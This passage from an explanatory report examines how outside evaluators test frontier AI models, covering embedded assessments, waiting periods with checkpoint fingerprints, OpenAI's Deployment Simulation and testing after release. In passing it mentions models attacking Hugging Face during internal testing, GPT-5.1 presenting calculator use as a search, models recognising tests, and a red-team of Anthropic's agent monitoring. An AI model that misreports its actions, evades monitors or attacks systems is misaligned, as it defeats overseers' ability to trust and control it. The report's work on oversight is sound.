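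A log would also help with the version problem, although Apollo proposes it for another reason. If readers know where the developer branched and what training it added afterwards, they can work out whether the released model descends from the tested copy. Labels such as "near-final" don't provide that information.

The main obstacle is secrecy. Bulk training data is fairly easy to protect, since an evaluator can study it on the developer's machines without taking it away. But a detail of the training method may be short enough to remember, so the developer has to rely on a confidentiality agreement. Apollo suggests starting with an old training run, or with only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently.

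Reviews can run alongside training, so Apollo doesn't expect them to delay releases. It is less optimistic that companies will want them, because developers already look hard for faults that hurt the product, and outsiders would mostly be looking for faults that don't. Apollo plans to carry out such reviews itself, so it has an interest in promoting them, but admitting doubts about demand goes against that interest.

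### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, several company leaders endorsed embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside a developer with access to its staff and systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to them. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

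METR had already tried the method in March, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several unknown vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues count this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. They want such assessments to cover at least three areas: how well a company monitors its internal agents, what restrictions it puts on them, and whether its models stay aligned throughout their lifecycle.

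They argue that assessments should never stop. Evaluators would follow changes as they happen, test whether repairs work, and publish a detailed report at least every three months. A serious incident or major change would prompt a separate investigation. They accept periodic reviews of flexible length as an interim measure where a company can't yet manage continuous assessment.

The evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments. The developer could remove sensitive information from a report, but could not remove findings because it disliked them. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for similar terms. It also asks that evaluators accept no payment that depends on their findings and be protected from retaliation, including lawsuits. These conditions matter more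 in a long assessment, because an evaluator who has worked inside a company for a year has more to lose by offending it.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that embedded evaluators may accidentally see trade secrets, that companies may fear embarrassing or legally risky discoveries, and that the work takes time on both sides. They point out that nuclear power, banking and food production already have on-site inspection. Vetting, supervision and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor would reduce the risk to trade secrets.

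A shortage of evaluators may be harder to fix. A pilot on part of one company's monitoring took one person three weeks. Continuous work at every frontier developer would take many more people with rare skills, and the organisations that would do it also test models before launch.

### OpenAI's first pilots

OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on November 16, 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces many of the terms, and Apollo and the nonprofit research lab Transluce published their own terms.

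| Assessor | Length | Subject | Versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four months, six people | Whether models try to subvert their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | At first, selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints |
| METR | – | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Relevant checkpoints from that run |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, at least one of them internal only |
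| Goodfire | – | What happens inside models during training | – |

METR's task is close to the training-run assessment that Apollo called for in July. METR can sample checkpoints, read training records and choose its own priorities within the agreed run.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions: whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can bring it out, whether it occurs during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Four months is about 85 working days, whereas Apollo had three days for GPT-6 Astra. It is also longer than OpenAI's recent gaps between major models. GPT-5.6 and Astra launched eight weeks apart, so Apollo might not finish its work on one model until after OpenAI had released the next.

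Many researchers think the pilots fall short of what Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety group Nightingale, objects that the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to that of employees.

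OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to staff outside the approved group. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to start it, but thought it didn't meet Altman's commitment.

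By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were publicly disagreeing about the scope. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access the company had intended and that discussions were continuing. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

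If Meinke is right, Apollo has months to study a narrow slice of one run, and even a thorough study would reveal little about other stages of training or the copies that staff use. The public may also learn less than the assessors. Transluce can examine at least one internal-only model but can't publish results about it, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Apollo can explain publicly how limits on its access affected its conclusions.

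### A wait before internal use

In an essay published on November 30, 2026, Amodei announced a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to improve future models, according to Gangwar's *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026). *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (Radar Digital, 2026) describes the wait as experimental. Amodei also wants a legal restriction of 60 to 90 days on this kind of self-improvement.

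Fourteen days contain ten weekdays, as long as METR had with Claude Mythos 5.1. Sixty days contain at least 42 weekdays, about twice the 20 business days in the EU's code. But a wait only creates an opportunity to test, which helps outside evaluators if the company gives them the model on the first day. Anthropic's wait also doesn't cover other internal uses of a new model.

Anna Wang proposes tying the wait to a particular copy of the model. The developer would file the checkpoint's fingerprint with an auditor a number of days, initially ten, before using the checkpoint internally. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string calculated from a file. The same file always gives the same string, and any change to the file gives a different one. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the string, so the developer could register a model without revealing its weights.

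In practice, the developer could calculate the finished checkpoint's fingerprint and send it to the auditor, who would record the date. Evaluators would test the checkpoint during the wait and note the fingerprint of their copy. When staff began using the model, the auditor would calculate the fingerprint of the copy on the company's servers. If all three fingerprints matched, the tested weights would be identical to those in use and the developer would have registered them on time, so nobody would have to rely on a word like "representative".

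Several details would determine whether this worked:

- **What counts as a new version.** A fingerprint doesn't show how much a model has changed. A company that makes a tiny correction, or stores the same weights in a more compact format, gets a new fingerprint and would have to start the wait again unless the rules made an exception.
- **What the fingerprint covers.** The developer could also register system prompts and filter settings, but it changes those much more often than the weights.
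- **Who checks the servers.** A company could register one checkpoint and run another. The auditor needs some way to inspect what is actually running.
- **What counts as use.** OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal testing. A rule that allowed testing during the wait would not have prevented that, and a rule that banned it would leave nothing to learn from the wait.
- **How long the wait is.** Ten calendar days contain only six to eight weekdays, which is less than METR's standard test can take.

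How much a wait slows a company depends on how it uses its models. If it made a new version every week and each one waited ten days, staff would always work with a slightly old model but would still get a new one weekly. The delays add up only when a company needs each model to build the next. Four generations with a 14-day wait each would take eight weeks longer, a substantial delay at Anthropic's recent pace. But slowing that cycle is part of Amodei's purpose.

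Amodei also postponed the pretraining of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. The delay may make the next model safer, but it doesn't by itself give outsiders more time to test any existing model.

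### Forecasting from past conversations

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes Deployment Simulation, a method meant to predict, before a model's release, how it will behave afterwards. OpenAI takes recent conversations between users and an older model, removes the older model's last answer and has the new model write its own. Automated checks then count how often the new answers contain problems such as lying about using a tool. OpenAI uses only conversations from users who let it use their data to improve models, and removes identifying information first.

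To test the method, OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it recorded predictions for 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour in advance, then compared them with the model's behaviour after release. It made its predictions for earlier models in hindsight, so they are weaker evidence.

The median error across all these forecasts was a factor of 1.5. If a problem actually occurred 10 times in 100,000 messages, a typical forecast would have been 15 or about 7. Some errors were roughly ten times larger. For behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the method predicted both the direction of the change and the new rate better than OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts. But the median error is as large as the smallest of these changes, so a single forecast of a modest rise is weak grounds for delaying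 a launch.

Models also seem unable to distinguish simulated conversations from real ones. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly 100% of traditional tests. This may be the method's greatest advantage, since awareness of being tested had stopped Apollo from assessing Claude Opus 4.6. The replays would also have revealed the one new form of misalignment that OpenAI found in this traffic, in which GPT-5.1 used a browser tool as a calculator and presented this as a search.

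OpenAI has extended the method to internal use. It used GPT-5.5 to replay 120,000 tasks that employees had given to coding agents running on GPT-5.4. Letting the agents act on live systems would have been dangerous, so another AI model imitated the tools' responses. At first, an automated judge could easily tell the imitations from real sessions. After OpenAI gave the imitating model more information, such as a copy of the code at the time, the judge did little better than guessing. In the replays, GPT-5.5 appeared more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

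OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Even at that rate, OpenAI would have to replay about 600,000 messages to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Old conversations also can't show what people will ask of a more capable model, and they may not include the criminals who will attack it after launch. Because the method partly relies on reading a model's reasoning, it could miss problems in a model that hides its intentions.

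Outsiders can't easily repeat the work because the conversations are private. OpenAI tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, as a substitute. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI data. Tests with WildChat still identified the better of two models more often than chance. An evaluator could prepare such a test before the model arrives and repeat it on each new checkpoint with little extra work.

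### Testing after release

Once a model is public, evaluators can study the actual product for as long as it stays available and check earlier predictions against it. OpenAI measured its prediction errors by running the same measurements on real conversations after each launch. Few outside tests before release have had a comparable check.

Testing the public product has its own drawbacks. An evaluator without special access has to work around filters and refusals, and any findings come when the public is already at risk. A company can respond by tightening filters or withdrawing the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but nobody can recall a model such as gpt-oss once people have downloaded its weights.

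### Time, version or neither

| Approach | More time to test? | Same version tested and used? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests during training | Yes | No, unless evaluators repeat them on the final weights |
| Review of the training run | Yes | Partly: it can show how the tested and released copies are related |
| Continuous embedded assessment | Yes | Yes, if evaluators can follow a model from training into use |
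| Embedded pilot limited to one part of one run | Yes, for that part | No |
| Waiting period alone | Yes, if outsiders get the model during the wait | Not guaranteed |
| Waiting period with a filed fingerprint | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, for the weights |
| Deployment Simulation | Partly: computing replaces some manual work | Yes, if the developer runs it on the release checkpoint |
| Tests after release | Yes | Yes, until the next update |
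| Postponed pretraining | No | No |

Deployment Simulation saves time only in testing for fairly common behaviour. Testing whether a model can build a weapon or break into a network still requires slow elicitation, and replaying ordinary conversations does little to shorten it.

Some of these approaches would work better together. A fingerprint depends on somebody checking what the company is running, and an embedded evaluator with access to its servers could do that. A ten-day wait would probably be too short for a full evaluation from scratch, but evaluators who had already spent months with earlier copies could use it to repeat their most important tests on the registered weights.
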